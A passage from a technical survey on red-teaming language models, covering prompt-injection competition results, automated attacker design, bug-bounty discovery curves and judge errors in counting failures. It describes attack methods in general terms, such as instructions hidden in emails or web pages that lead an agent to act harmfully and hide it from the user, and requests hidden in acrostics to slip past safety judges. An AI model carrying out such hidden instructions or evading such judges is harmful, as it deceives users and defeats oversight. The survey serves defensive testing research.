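The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One query per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, this rose to nearly 100% for most models, including two that had not taken part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that nearly all agents fail within 10 to 100 queries in most scenarios. These queries reused attacks that people had already found through 1.8 million attempts. As with fuzzing, finding a new failure takes far more attempts than repeating a known one.

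*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a second competition, which recorded how successes accumulated. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. For an attempt to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt on a model had an equal chance of success, the first success would take about 200 attempts on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

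For every model, cumulative successes rose in a nearly straight line. The count excluded only exact copies of an attack, so a slightly reworded attack counted as another success. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 1,670 times in the main analysis, at least once in each of the 37 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one distinct failure, at least 97% of the successful attacks were repeats. The curve of distinct failures must therefore have flattened while the curve of successes kept climbing.

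For some models, the line also became steeper partway through. Dziemian and colleagues link the sharpest bends, for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, to the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios. The most widely successful template appeared in 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that broke Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 2025 competition showed a similar pattern. A tester can therefore try attacks that broke a weak model on a strong one, find nothing, and learn very little about how many failures remain in the strong model.

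Gray Swan held further rounds of the series in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. This keeps the test current, but a change in the success rate between rounds could come from the models, the scenarios or the participants, so it can't show whether failures in any one system are running out.

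### More attempts from automation

Programs can make far more attempts than people, so automated attacks should show how often new failures still appear after many attempts. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) examined 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with puzzles in which users attack a language model. Most users tried only a few of the puzzles.

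The researchers counted each user's work on one puzzle as a single case. Users who relied at least partly on automation solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, nearly 60 times the manual average of 8.0, while the solution rate with automation was about one and a half times as high.

This looks like steeply diminishing returns, but the comparison is rough. Mulla and colleagues classified sessions as automated partly by their number of requests, so part of the gap in attempts comes from the definition. Users also had little reason to write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in a few minutes, so automation was more common on hard puzzles, which would make automation look less effective than it is. But users who can write such programs may also be better attackers, which would make it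 look more effective.

One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, after trying many small variations of a database request. A person solved another puzzle in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle. In both cases the user knew what to look for, so these results measure how many attempts it took to reach a known goal, not how many unknown failures a system has.

The puzzles varied widely in difficulty. The share of submissions that succeeded ranged from 28.14% on the easiest to 0.03% on the hardest, a nearly thousandfold difference. If the failures within one chatbot vary as much in how hard they are to find, its discovery curve should keep rising slowly for a long time, as discovery curves do in fuzzing.

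### Why newcomers find more bugs

Companies that run bug bounties pay outside researchers only for valid discoveries of security flaws, so the records are closer to a count of distinct failures than the competition results are. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform.

Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch. The typical weekly number then fell in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. If the formula held from the start, the total would grow as t^0.6, the power law in the first table, so doubling a programme's age would multiply its total by about 1.5.

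Adding researchers had a larger effect. The total number of bugs grew in proportion to h^1.1, where h is the number of researchers taking part. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs, so the average per researcher was slightly higher in larger programmes.

Maillart and colleagues explain this with a theory from earlier work on software testing. Each researcher's skills and habits lead them to use the software in ways that others don't, which exposes some bugs that nobody else would notice. Once a researcher has found those, the rest are much harder for that person to find, though some may be easy for the next researcher. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping those who have already done well.

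The totals support this advice better than the individual records do. In the upper part of the distribution, about a third of the researchers who found more than ten bugs in a programme found more than 20. By the same formula, 74% of those who found more than five went on to find more than six, while 92% of those who found more than 20 went on to find more than 21. The researchers who had found the most were therefore the most likely to find another, probably because some are far more skilled. A company shouldn't assume that any given newcomer will do better than its best veteran.

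Two other things could distort the comparison. Large companies may attract more researchers and also have more software with bugs, which would make additional people look more productive than they are. Researchers also leave old programmes for new ones, where easy bugs remain, so reports to an old programme can fall even if each hour of work is as productive as before. The records don't include hours worked, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from bugs becoming scarcer.

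### Few failures left, or few ideas left

When a tester finds few new failures, trying a new tester or method can show whether few failures remain or the first tester has few ideas left. More queries from the same tester usually can't, because they will find little in either case.

Suppose tester A has run the 1,000-query campaign and its curve is nearly flat. Tester B, who uses a different method and hasn't seen A's findings, sends 250 queries to the same version of the chatbot. As a control, A sends another 250 and finds about two new failures, in line with the earlier forecast. The same judge checks all the responses.

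| Distinct failures B finds | Already on A's list | New | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | Few failures remain that either method can find |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | A had run out of ideas |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | B's method may be too weak to show anything |

The middle column matters because it shows that B can find failures. If B finds none, the team could try B's method on an older version with known weaknesses before drawing any conclusion.

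B's seven new failures to A's two are suggestive but not conclusive. If A and B were equally likely to find a new failure, B would do at least this well about 9% of the time. If three such comparisons gave a total of 21 new failures for B and six for A, the chance of B doing at least that well would be well below 1%.

The team should also change the tester and the method one at a time if it can. Having a new person use A's method shows whether A had run out of ideas, and having A use a new method shows whether the old one had stopped producing new failures. Reading A's findings first would give B a head start, but the team could then no longer learn from how much their findings overlap.

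If B finds many new failures, as happened in Ganguli and colleagues' informal testing, the flat curve didn't mean that the system was nearly free of them. A result where B finds only what A found is less conclusive, because both may still be missing the same hard cases. In Gray Swan's second competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. Those scenarios may be very hard to break, or breaking them may take an idea that no participant had.

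### Data that would settle the shape

A short campaign can't show which bending curve the count of new failures follows. For the 2,000 queries after the 1,000-query campaign, the earlier forecasts for equally likely failures and for a power law differ by only about four failures, with a logarithmic curve between them, and chance alone could move the result by about three. Over the first 9,000 queries after the campaign, the forecasts are far enough apart to distinguish, at about 8 new failures if all are equally likely, 17 for a logarithmic curve and 30 for a power law. A team that wants to know the curve's shape therefore has to run about ten times as many queries as in the original campaign.

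The team also needs to record every query in order, including the harmless ones, with the tester, method, system version, judge's verdict and class of failure. It should keep the version and the definition of a distinct failure fixed throughout. A separate curve for each tester and method would show whether a bend in the combined curve came from the system or from a change in who was testing. The team should also record human testers' hours, because a person may spend much longer on each query as ideas become scarce.

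Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 attack strategies and shared the full data with the UK and US government institutes. Those institutes could count each combination of scenario and strategy once per model and plot the running total against the number of attempts. An attempt uses about four strategies on average, so they would need a rule for deciding which one caused the failure. Even a rough plot would show how quickly new combinations ran out, which the published count of successes can't show.

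## Whether to spend queries on variety or on what already works

A tester who has just found a failure can use the next query to try a variation of it or something different. The variation is more likely to succeed, but it will probably reveal nothing new. Automated attackers make this choice thousands of times in a campaign, and which option they pick depends largely on how their designers reward them.

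### Attackers that learn one trick

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. The model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. Training then makes prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one kind of attack works better than the rest, the model writes it more often, and the resulting rewards shift the model further towards it.

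Suppose a chatbot has three weaknesses, and attacks on them succeed 80%, 40% and 20% of the time. An attacker that uses only the most reliable attack succeeds 80% of the time, and mixing in the others would lower that rate. If its designers reward only success, repeating that attack is its best strategy.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, met this problem early. They had a language model write opening questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. They compared four ways of producing the questions:

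- With a one-line instruction and no further training, the model wrote half a million questions. About 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, which gave 18,444 failures.
- Showing the model earlier questions as examples, mostly ones that had worked, raised the success rate and kept about the same variety.
- Training the model to imitate successful questions gave a similar success rate with less variety.
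- Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

The reinforcement learning already included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's writing, and the 40% came from the weakest penalty reported. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human attackers. Tava's attacker, trained much later and rewarded only for success, narrowed in a similar way, towards fiction and hypotheticals.

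### Rewarding more than success

One remedy is to add a bonus for novelty:

score = chance of success + λ × distance from earlier prompts

Suppose a rewording of a known attack succeeds 80% of the time and is at a distance of 0.1 from earlier prompts, while an unfamiliar attack succeeds 20% of the time and is at a distance of 0.9. The unfamiliar attack scores higher once λ is above 0.75. The attacker keeps repeating itself if λ is too low, and can score well with new but useless prompts if λ is too high.

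*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) offers direct evidence that such a bonus matters. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that favoured variety within each batch, their attackers produced only a very narrow range of prompts. One sample prompt just repeated the words "would" and "you".

Another remedy is an archive, as in Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The program keeps a grid with, for example, ten risk areas as rows and ten attack styles as columns, and each of the 100 cells stores the best attempt of that kind so far. The program makes new attempts by changing stored ones. It stores a new attempt if the cell is empty or the judge rates it higher than the one already there, so repeated successes in the same cell add nothing unless they improve on the best so far. The drawback is that designers have to choose the rows and columns in advance,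 and the grid can keep only one of two different weaknesses that fall in the same cell.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% of HarmBench test cases against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 82% for the paper's own attacker. These figures come from a competitor of Rainbow Teaming, and the comparison measures success and the number of queries but not variety. Rainbow Teaming is built to fill a grid with different kinds of attack, so it will tend to look weak by that standard.

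A third approach is to train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of always favouring the best one. The table shows this approach for the chatbot with three weaknesses, assuming each weakness has the same number of possible prompts.

| How the attacker divides its queries | 80% attack | 40% attack | 20% attack | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
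| To maximise success | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| In proportion to success squared | 76% | 19% | 5% | 70% |
| In proportion to success | 57% | 29% | 14% | 60% |
| Equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 47% |

Designers can use the exponent to set how much success they give up for variety. However, the method works on prompts rather than weaknesses, so if the most reliable attack has 1,000 possible wordings and each of the others has ten, that attack will still take more than 99% of the queries.

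*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2024) separates choosing a goal from trying to reach it. A language model first generates many varied goals, each with its own test of success. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker model to reach whichever goal it is given. An attack that achieves a different goal gets little reward, so the attacker can't rely on one kind of failure. It could still use the same trick for every goal, so it is also given its earlier attempts and gets extra reward for using a different style.

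The researchers report attacks that were more varied and only slightly less successful. They also found the training very sensitive. They used automated judges both to reward the attacker and to evaluate it, so an attacker trained on a judge's mistakes can look successful when the same kind of judge evaluates it.

### Success and variety side by side

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest recent comparison. Its attacker pairs a harmful request from a list of about 50,000 with a tactic from a list of about 13,000, and a language model turns the pair into an attack. An earlier system chose the pairs at random. The new one adds a small neural network that, before each attempt, predicts how well each of 500 random pairs will work and picks one. The choice also accounts for uncertainty in the predictions, so pairs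 unlike any already tried can still be chosen. The program never reuses a pair that has succeeded.

The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B by a cautious version, which explores more, and an aggressive version, which relies more on what has worked.

| | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
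| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive version had nearly three times as many successes as the cautious one but covered 20% fewer requests. If each request counts as a distinct failure, the average yield per query was 0.086 for random choice, 0.132 for the cautious version and 0.105 for the aggressive one. The order was the same for the other two models tested. If each tactic counts instead, the aggressive version has by far the highest yield, so the best strategy depends on what the team counts.

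Both counts are probably too high. Zymet and colleagues grouped the cautious version's successes by meaning and found 14 topics and nine families of tactics. Those allow at most 126 combinations, so if successes with the same topic and tactic family count as repeats, more than 90% of the 1,552 successes were repeats.

Using more tactics in each attack also produced fewer successes but covered more requests. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive version had 5,579 successes covering 1,900 requests with one tactic per attack, and 3,711 successes covering 2,725 requests with three.

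Wei and colleagues counted distinct vulnerabilities directly. Their full program found 47, across all six risk categories. Without the rule that kept prompts varied, it found 39, in four categories. With that rule but without the one requiring coverage of every category, it found 44, in only two categories. These totals are for one model, and the difference between 47 and 44 could be chance. The drop from six categories to two is harder to dismiss, and the total alone doesn't show it.

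### Following failures with CART

Zhang and colleagues' program, CART, chooses among 12 risk areas with a related method called Thompson sampling. For each area, the program draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, where f is the number of failures in n tests of that area. It then tests the area with the highest draw.

Suppose one area has failed 10 of 20 tests and another has passed its only test. The second area still has about a 26% chance of drawing the higher failure rate, because one test is little evidence. If it passes nine more, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

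This rule determines where to test. A separate rule makes each new test differ from earlier ones in features such as language, format or the role the user plays. The model that writes the tests receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five riskiest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an old pattern can return once it drops off this list.

They compared CART with replaying stored prompts unchanged. With the language model Kimi K2.6 as the target, replay found failures in 0% to 5.5% of tests, depending on the judge. In each of the 49 pairings of test-writing model and judge described earlier, CART found failures in a higher share of tests than replay did with the same judge.

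This is good evidence that fixed prompts understate what an adaptive attacker can find, but weaker evidence for CART's way of dividing queries, because replay also lacks a model that rewrites the prompts. The choice of that model accounted for about 74% of the variation among the 49 runs. To isolate the benefit of following failures, researchers would need to keep the same test-writing model and choose risk areas at random.

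Adaptive testing didn't raise every score. On tests of whether models follow the right instructions, the average risk score for Kimi was 0.17 with CART and 0.52 with replay, though the two sets of tests weren't matched.

### Varied responses to one prompt

Testers can also look for variety in the target's responses. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) observe in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that most responses to a harmful request are similar refusals. Their program begins 1,024 responses to the same prompt and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256 that are fluent and far apart in meaning, continues them, and repeats the selection until 16 complete responses remain.

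On four small open models, at least one of the 16 responses was unsafe for 83% of prompts on average, compared with 45% for 16 independent responses. With 64 responses, the figures were 96% and 70%.

The comparison is fair if people have to read every finished response, since both methods produce the same number, but less fair if computation is the main constraint. If every response runs to its full length, the program generates about 94,000 tokens to produce its 16 responses, enough for 184 full-length independent responses. Sampling 64 independent responses reached 70%, and sampling 1,024 reached about 96%, so with equal computation the program's advantage is at most 13 percentage points and could be zero or negative.

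Hajra and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety helped repair models, by training models on the unsafe responses that each method had found. Attacks then succeeded 24% of the time against models trained on the varied responses and 36% of the time against models trained on independent ones. Their method usually found more unsafe responses as well as more varied ones, so the improvement may come partly from quantity.

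### Reliable attackers and varied attackers

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, compared AI models as attackers instead of targets. Each model tried 100 times to break into the same server, which had three planted weaknesses. Erdem recorded the path of each run, the order in which the model moved through stages such as scanning and attacking each service.

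| Attacker | Runs exploiting all three weaknesses | Runs exploiting none | Different paths | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 | 48 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 | 98 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 21 | 69 | 12 |

A fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 61 of 100 runs and took 28 different paths across all 100. Its results aren't comparable with the others because service outages cut short 39 of its runs and it ran with a setting that makes responses more random.

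GPT-4o-mini's 98 paths all lead to the same three weaknesses, so they are not 98 distinct failures. Based on the number of weaknesses exploited in each run, a team could expect a single run to find 2.69 of the three with Gemini and 2.50 with GPT-4o-mini. With enough runs, the team would find all three with either model.

Variety might have mattered more on a server with unknown weaknesses off the usual path. In 49 of its runs, GPT-4o-mini tried passwords from one service on another, which Gemini never did. But GPT-4o-mini's runs were also about 50% longer, which gave it more time to try things. The study can't show whether its varied paths would uncover more weaknesses, because the tested server had no others.

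### What text distance misses

Most studies of variety measure differences between texts. A common score is Self-BLEU, which *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) defines as the average overlap in wording between each text and all the others in the set. A lower score means more variety. Each text is more likely to have a close match in a larger set, so researchers comparing two methods have to draw samples of equal size from each. Other scores convert each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure the distances between these lists.

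Neither kind of score measures how many distinct weaknesses an attacker has found. An attacker could translate one successful prompt into 20 languages and get an excellent Self-BLEU score after finding only one weakness. Measures of meaning would rate many of the translations as similar, but they could still make one trick look like several if the attacker applied it to poisons, fraud and hacking.

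Averaging causes another problem. Suppose two attackers each produce 100 successful attacks, and attacks on the same weakness are 0.1 apart.

| | Weaknesses | Attacks on each | Distance between weaknesses | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker C | 2 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Attacker D | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

Attacker C has a higher diversity score than attacker D, although D found five times as many weaknesses. Similarly, Zymet and colleagues found that random choice and the cautious version had almost the same average similarity, but the cautious version covered 53% more requests.

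The risk is greater when the same kind of score both guides the search and measures its variety. Hajra and colleagues select responses that are far apart, then use nine measures of wording or meaning to show that the unsafe ones are varied. Those measures show that the selection worked, but not how many different failures it found. A sudden fall in a text score is still a useful warning, since it probably means the attacker has begun to repeat itself.

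### Sending the next query where most is missing

Rules that follow success don't distinguish between an attacker that finds ten different failures and one that finds the same failure ten times. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) presents a rule that does. The problem came from electricity grids, where operators may have only minutes to find which of more than 100,000 possible faults could bring down the system. The operators have several ways of suggesting faults to simulate, and finding the same dangerous fault twice is useless.

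Their algorithm, Good-UCB, gives each source of queries an index and sends the next query to the source with the highest one:

index = f₁/n + C × √(ln(4t)/n)

Here n is the number of queries the source has made, and t is the index of the next query, counted across the whole campaign. f₁ is the number of failures that this source has found exactly once and no other source has found. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. The second is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by C, that shrinks as the source makes more queries.

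Suppose attacker A has run the 1,000-query campaign and attacker B has made 200 queries. B has found two failures that A missed, one of them twice. The table uses C = 0.05.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 | 200 |
| Failing responses | 60 | 3 |
| Success rate | 6% | 1.5% |
| Singletons | 8 | 1 |
| Estimated missing mass | 0.80% | 0.50% |
| Bonus | 0.46% | 1.03% |
| Index | 1.26% | 1.53% |

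Thompson sampling based on success, as in CART, and a rule based on the estimated missing mass alone would both almost always choose A. Good-UCB chooses B, because 200 queries leave much more doubt about what B could find.

If B finds nothing, its index falls below A's after about 70 more queries, and the next query goes to A. If B finds another new failure straight away, it can continue to about 390 queries before A's index is higher. If B finds its only singleton again, it has no singletons left and the next query goes to A. Finding the same failure again therefore lowers a source's index, whereas training by reward would reinforce the repeated success.

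The bonus prevents a source from being permanently dropped after an unlucky start. Without it, A would get every query until its estimate fell below 0.5%, and B's estimate would not change in the meantime.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that if the sources' failures don't overlap, always choosing the source with the highest true missing mass finds the most failures on average. If the failures do overlap, this strategy may not find the most. Suppose one attacker always finds failure X, a second finds either X or Y with a 40% chance of each, and a third finds either X or Z with a 40% chance of each. With two queries, a team that starts with the first attacker can expect to find 1.4 distinct failures, while a team that uses the other two once each can expect 1.44.

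They also calculate how many extra queries a team needs if it divides them equally, in a simplified case where each source draws from the same large number of equally likely items. Suppose 8% of one source's items and 1% of the other's are failures, and the team wants to reduce the missing mass of both to 0.5%. The best policy needs queries in proportion to ln(8/0.5) + ln(1/0.5), or about 3.5. Equal division needs 2 × ln(8/0.5), or about 5.5, which is 60% more. The difference in failures found disappears in the long run, because the failures a team misses by choosing the wrong source are still there to find later.

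The guarantees are less helpful for a campaign of ordinary size. The main theorem about the number of failures found uses a C of about 4.2, which would give bonuses of 38% for A and 86% for B. These would be far larger than the estimates, which are below 1%, so the algorithm would do little except even out the number of queries between A and B. For 1,000 queries and two sources, the theorem limits the average shortfall to about 2,900 failures, more than the number of queries. A red team would have to choose a much smaller C by judgement, as in the example, and lose the theorem's guarantee.

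Good-UCB also assumes that each source's probabilities stay the same, but an attacker's probabilities change if it learns from its results. It weights all failures equally, whereas Jones and colleagues compare attackers by forecasting the worst query each is likely to find.

### When to repeat what works

Repeating an attack is the right choice for studying a known weakness. One success doesn't show whether an attack works half the time or once in 1,000 attempts. If the true rate is near half, about 100 attempts are enough to measure it to within ten percentage points.

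Following up on a weakness can also show how serious it is. In the 99-query CART run that concentrated on two risk areas, the highest risk score rose from zero in the opening survey to 4.37 out of 5. A real attacker needs only one weakness, so a developer who wants to know how much harm a weakness could do has to exploit it too.

Confirming a fix takes many more queries. By the rule of three, a developer needs to try about 300 reworded attacks without a success to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks still work. Doing this for all 20 failures found in the 1,000-query campaign would take 6,000 queries, while doing it for only two serious failures would take 600.

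The team should keep such queries out of its estimates of what remains undiscovered. If it reproduces each of the eight singletons once, no singletons will be left, and the estimated missing mass will fall from 0.8% to zero even though the team hasn't looked for new failures.

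## Whether two failures are the same failure

Singletons, doubletons and yield per query all depend on which failing responses the testers treat as repeats. Two careful teams can group the same responses differently, and as a result their estimates of the failures still undiscovered can differ several-fold.

### Four ways to group the same responses

Suppose a chatbot gives four failing responses.

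| Response | What the user wanted | How the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| A | Help with a poison | As a scene from a novel |
| B | Help with a poison | The same scene, reworded |
| C | Help with a fraud | As a scene from a novel |
| D | Help with a poison | In a rarely used language |

Grouping by wording gives four failures. Grouping by method gives two, because A, B and C all use the novel. Grouping by harm also gives two, but D belongs with A and B, and C is alone.

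Developers would usually prefer to group failures by cause, since they want to know how many things to fix. One test is whether a single repair stops both failures. For a language model, the answer depends on the repair. Training the model to be more careful with fiction might stop A, B and C, while a filter for poison recipes in responses would stop A, B and D. The team also can't run this test until it has made the repair, which may be long after it had to decide when to stop red teaming.

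How failures are grouped changes how many a real campaign finds. *ASPIRE* reports one set of successful attacks on AI agents as 6 methods, 43 harmful consequences, 40 environments where an attacker could hide instructions, or 96 combinations of the three. The grouping also affects which defence looks best. Of three defences, PI-Guard had the lowest attack success rate, but MELON left the fewest combinations, 78 to PI-Guard's 84. No defence reduced the number of methods.

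Timm and colleagues count combinations of techniques, and their 67 building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. Experts found universal jailbreaks far more often than random search did, but both searches tended to succeed and fail in the same risk areas, with a correlation of 0.93 across two models. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts attacked the same weak points more effectively and didn't find new kinds. The correlation supports this only modestly, because the same pattern would appear if the two searches exploited different weaknesses within each risk area.

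A red team that leaves the grouping to a program still has to decide which failures count as the same. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped 1,253 difficult tasks, mainly by which of 18 language models failed on each one. The program found 25 groups, and 23 when the researchers ran it again. It also set aside 2–3% of the tasks as "noise" because they fitted no group. Estimates of the missing mass depend on such isolated cases. A red team would have at least 30 singletons if it counted each of these tasks as a separate failure, but could have none if it discarded them.

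A program's totals are more useful for comparing models if it groups every model's failures in the same way, as *ProbeLLM* does. Even then, the program has more failures to divide into groups when a model makes more errors.

### How regrouping changes the estimates

In the 1,000-query campaign, the testers sorted 60 failing responses into 20 distinct failures. The table shows how the estimates change if they sort the responses differently. The estimated total is Chao1, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of distinct failures found.

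| | Found | Singletons | Doubletons | Estimated total | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grouping | 20 | 8 | 4 | 28 | 0.8% |
| Two doubletons split | 22 | 12 | 2 | 58 | 1.2% |
| Five false alarms removed | 15 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 0.3% |
| Every response separate | 60 | 60 | 0 | about 1,830 | 6% |
| All responses together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, the testers look again at two doubletons and decide that the two responses in each are different failures. The estimated total more than doubles, even though the chatbot hasn't changed, because the formula squares the number of singletons and divides by the number of doubletons. Splitting a doubleton adds two singletons and removes one doubleton.

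In the third row, a reviewer finds that the judge was wrong about five of the eight singletons. Those false alarms had added about 12 failures to the estimated total, five by being counted directly and about seven by raising the estimate of unseen failures.

The last two rows are the extremes. If every failing response counts as a separate failure, the next failing response is certain to be new, so the missing mass equals the 6% success rate. (With no doubletons, Chao1 adds roughly f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 instead.) If all 60 responses count as one failure, the campaign appears complete.

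### Why judge errors turn into singletons

A harmless response that the judge flags by mistake often resembles no real failure, so it forms a class of its own. Such mistakes matter less for common failures, since a failure seen nine times is still common if one of the nine responses was flagged by mistake. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) describes the same problem in biology, where a machine misreads the DNA of a known microbe and the result can look like a new species seen once. Species seen only once (singletons) can then make up more than 60% of the apparent species in a sample.

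A judge that wrongly flags only about 0.5% of the harmless responses will produce five false alarms in the 1,000-query campaign. Wan and colleagues compared eight judges, and the one with the fewest false alarms wrongly flagged 0.6%.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, against human labels, and *SARSteer* (2025) did the same for a language model that judged responses from audio models. The table combines their results with those for four of the judges that Wan and colleagues also tested against human labels.

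| Judge | Source | Flagged responses that people considered harmless | Harmful responses that the judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written criteria | Wan and colleagues | 17% | 19% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 18% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 31% | 6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Wan and colleagues | 78% | 73% |
| WildGuard, on harmful jailbreak prompts | *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | 40–42% | at most 9% |
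| Language model judge | *SARSteer* | 19% | 2% |

The studies used different responses, so the table doesn't rank the judges. Misses are sometimes more common than false alarms. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge made 10 false alarms and 26 misses in 270 responses. Misses also distort the counts, because missing one response turns a doubleton into a singleton or removes a singleton.

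Judges may do better when they can check for a concrete action. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with records of what AI agents had done. The two agreed in 94% of cases at one stage of the study and 98% at another, and every disagreement was a false alarm by the judge.

Some false alarms also repeat. All 43 false alarms in the *SARSteer* audit were refusals followed by harmless related material, such as advice on prevention. Grouping them by the form of the response would produce one large class, while grouping them by topic might produce dozens of small ones.

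False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The share of flagged responses that are real failures is:

πη/[πη + (1 − π)φ]

Here π is the share of all responses that are real failures, η is the share of those that the judge catches, and φ is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The paper puts simple phrase-matching judges at about η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3. If 1% of responses are real failures, only about 3% of the responses such a judge flags are real failures.

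Sorting the flagged responses with more judges may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses that one judge had already flagged. Four other judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at telling real failures from false alarms. They would do better on all the responses from an ordinary campaign, which include many obvious refusals, but a red team has to sort the flagged ones. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that all seven judges they tested missed more unsafe responses when the request was hidden in an acrostic.

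More queries don't solve the problem, because the judge keeps producing new false alarms. If it produces a unique false alarm in 0.6% of queries, f₁/n will stay at about 0.6% or higher however long the campaign lasts. A team that plans to stop when the estimate falls below 0.5% would probably never reach that threshold.

### When two success rates can be compared

A success rate depends on what testers count as a failure, but not on how they group failures. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates.

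The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. The earlier comparison between 392 responses per item and one response fails for the same reason.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, using a setting that makes responses highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 31% success for the plain requests with one attempt each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, which had about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, but the extra attempts could account for most of the best method's apparent advantage.

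The second condition is measurement validity, meaning each rate must measure what it is supposed to measure. Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and of ten political requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules, only one clearly did.

The judge can also make equally safe models look different. If a model's true failure rate is α, its expected measured rate is:

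ηα + φ(1 − α)

Suppose two models each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of failures and flags 16% of harmless responses, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Kaur criticises Chouldechova and colleagues for not working out where more data would help. More data wouldn't help in this example, because a larger sample would only make the two wrong figures more precise.

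*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) partly defends such comparisons. Its panel of judges flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, so it warns readers not to treat its unsafe-response rates as precise. But it uses the same judges to compare every system with a fixed reference, which should cancel some of the shared error. Errors cancel only if the judges make them about equally often on both systems.

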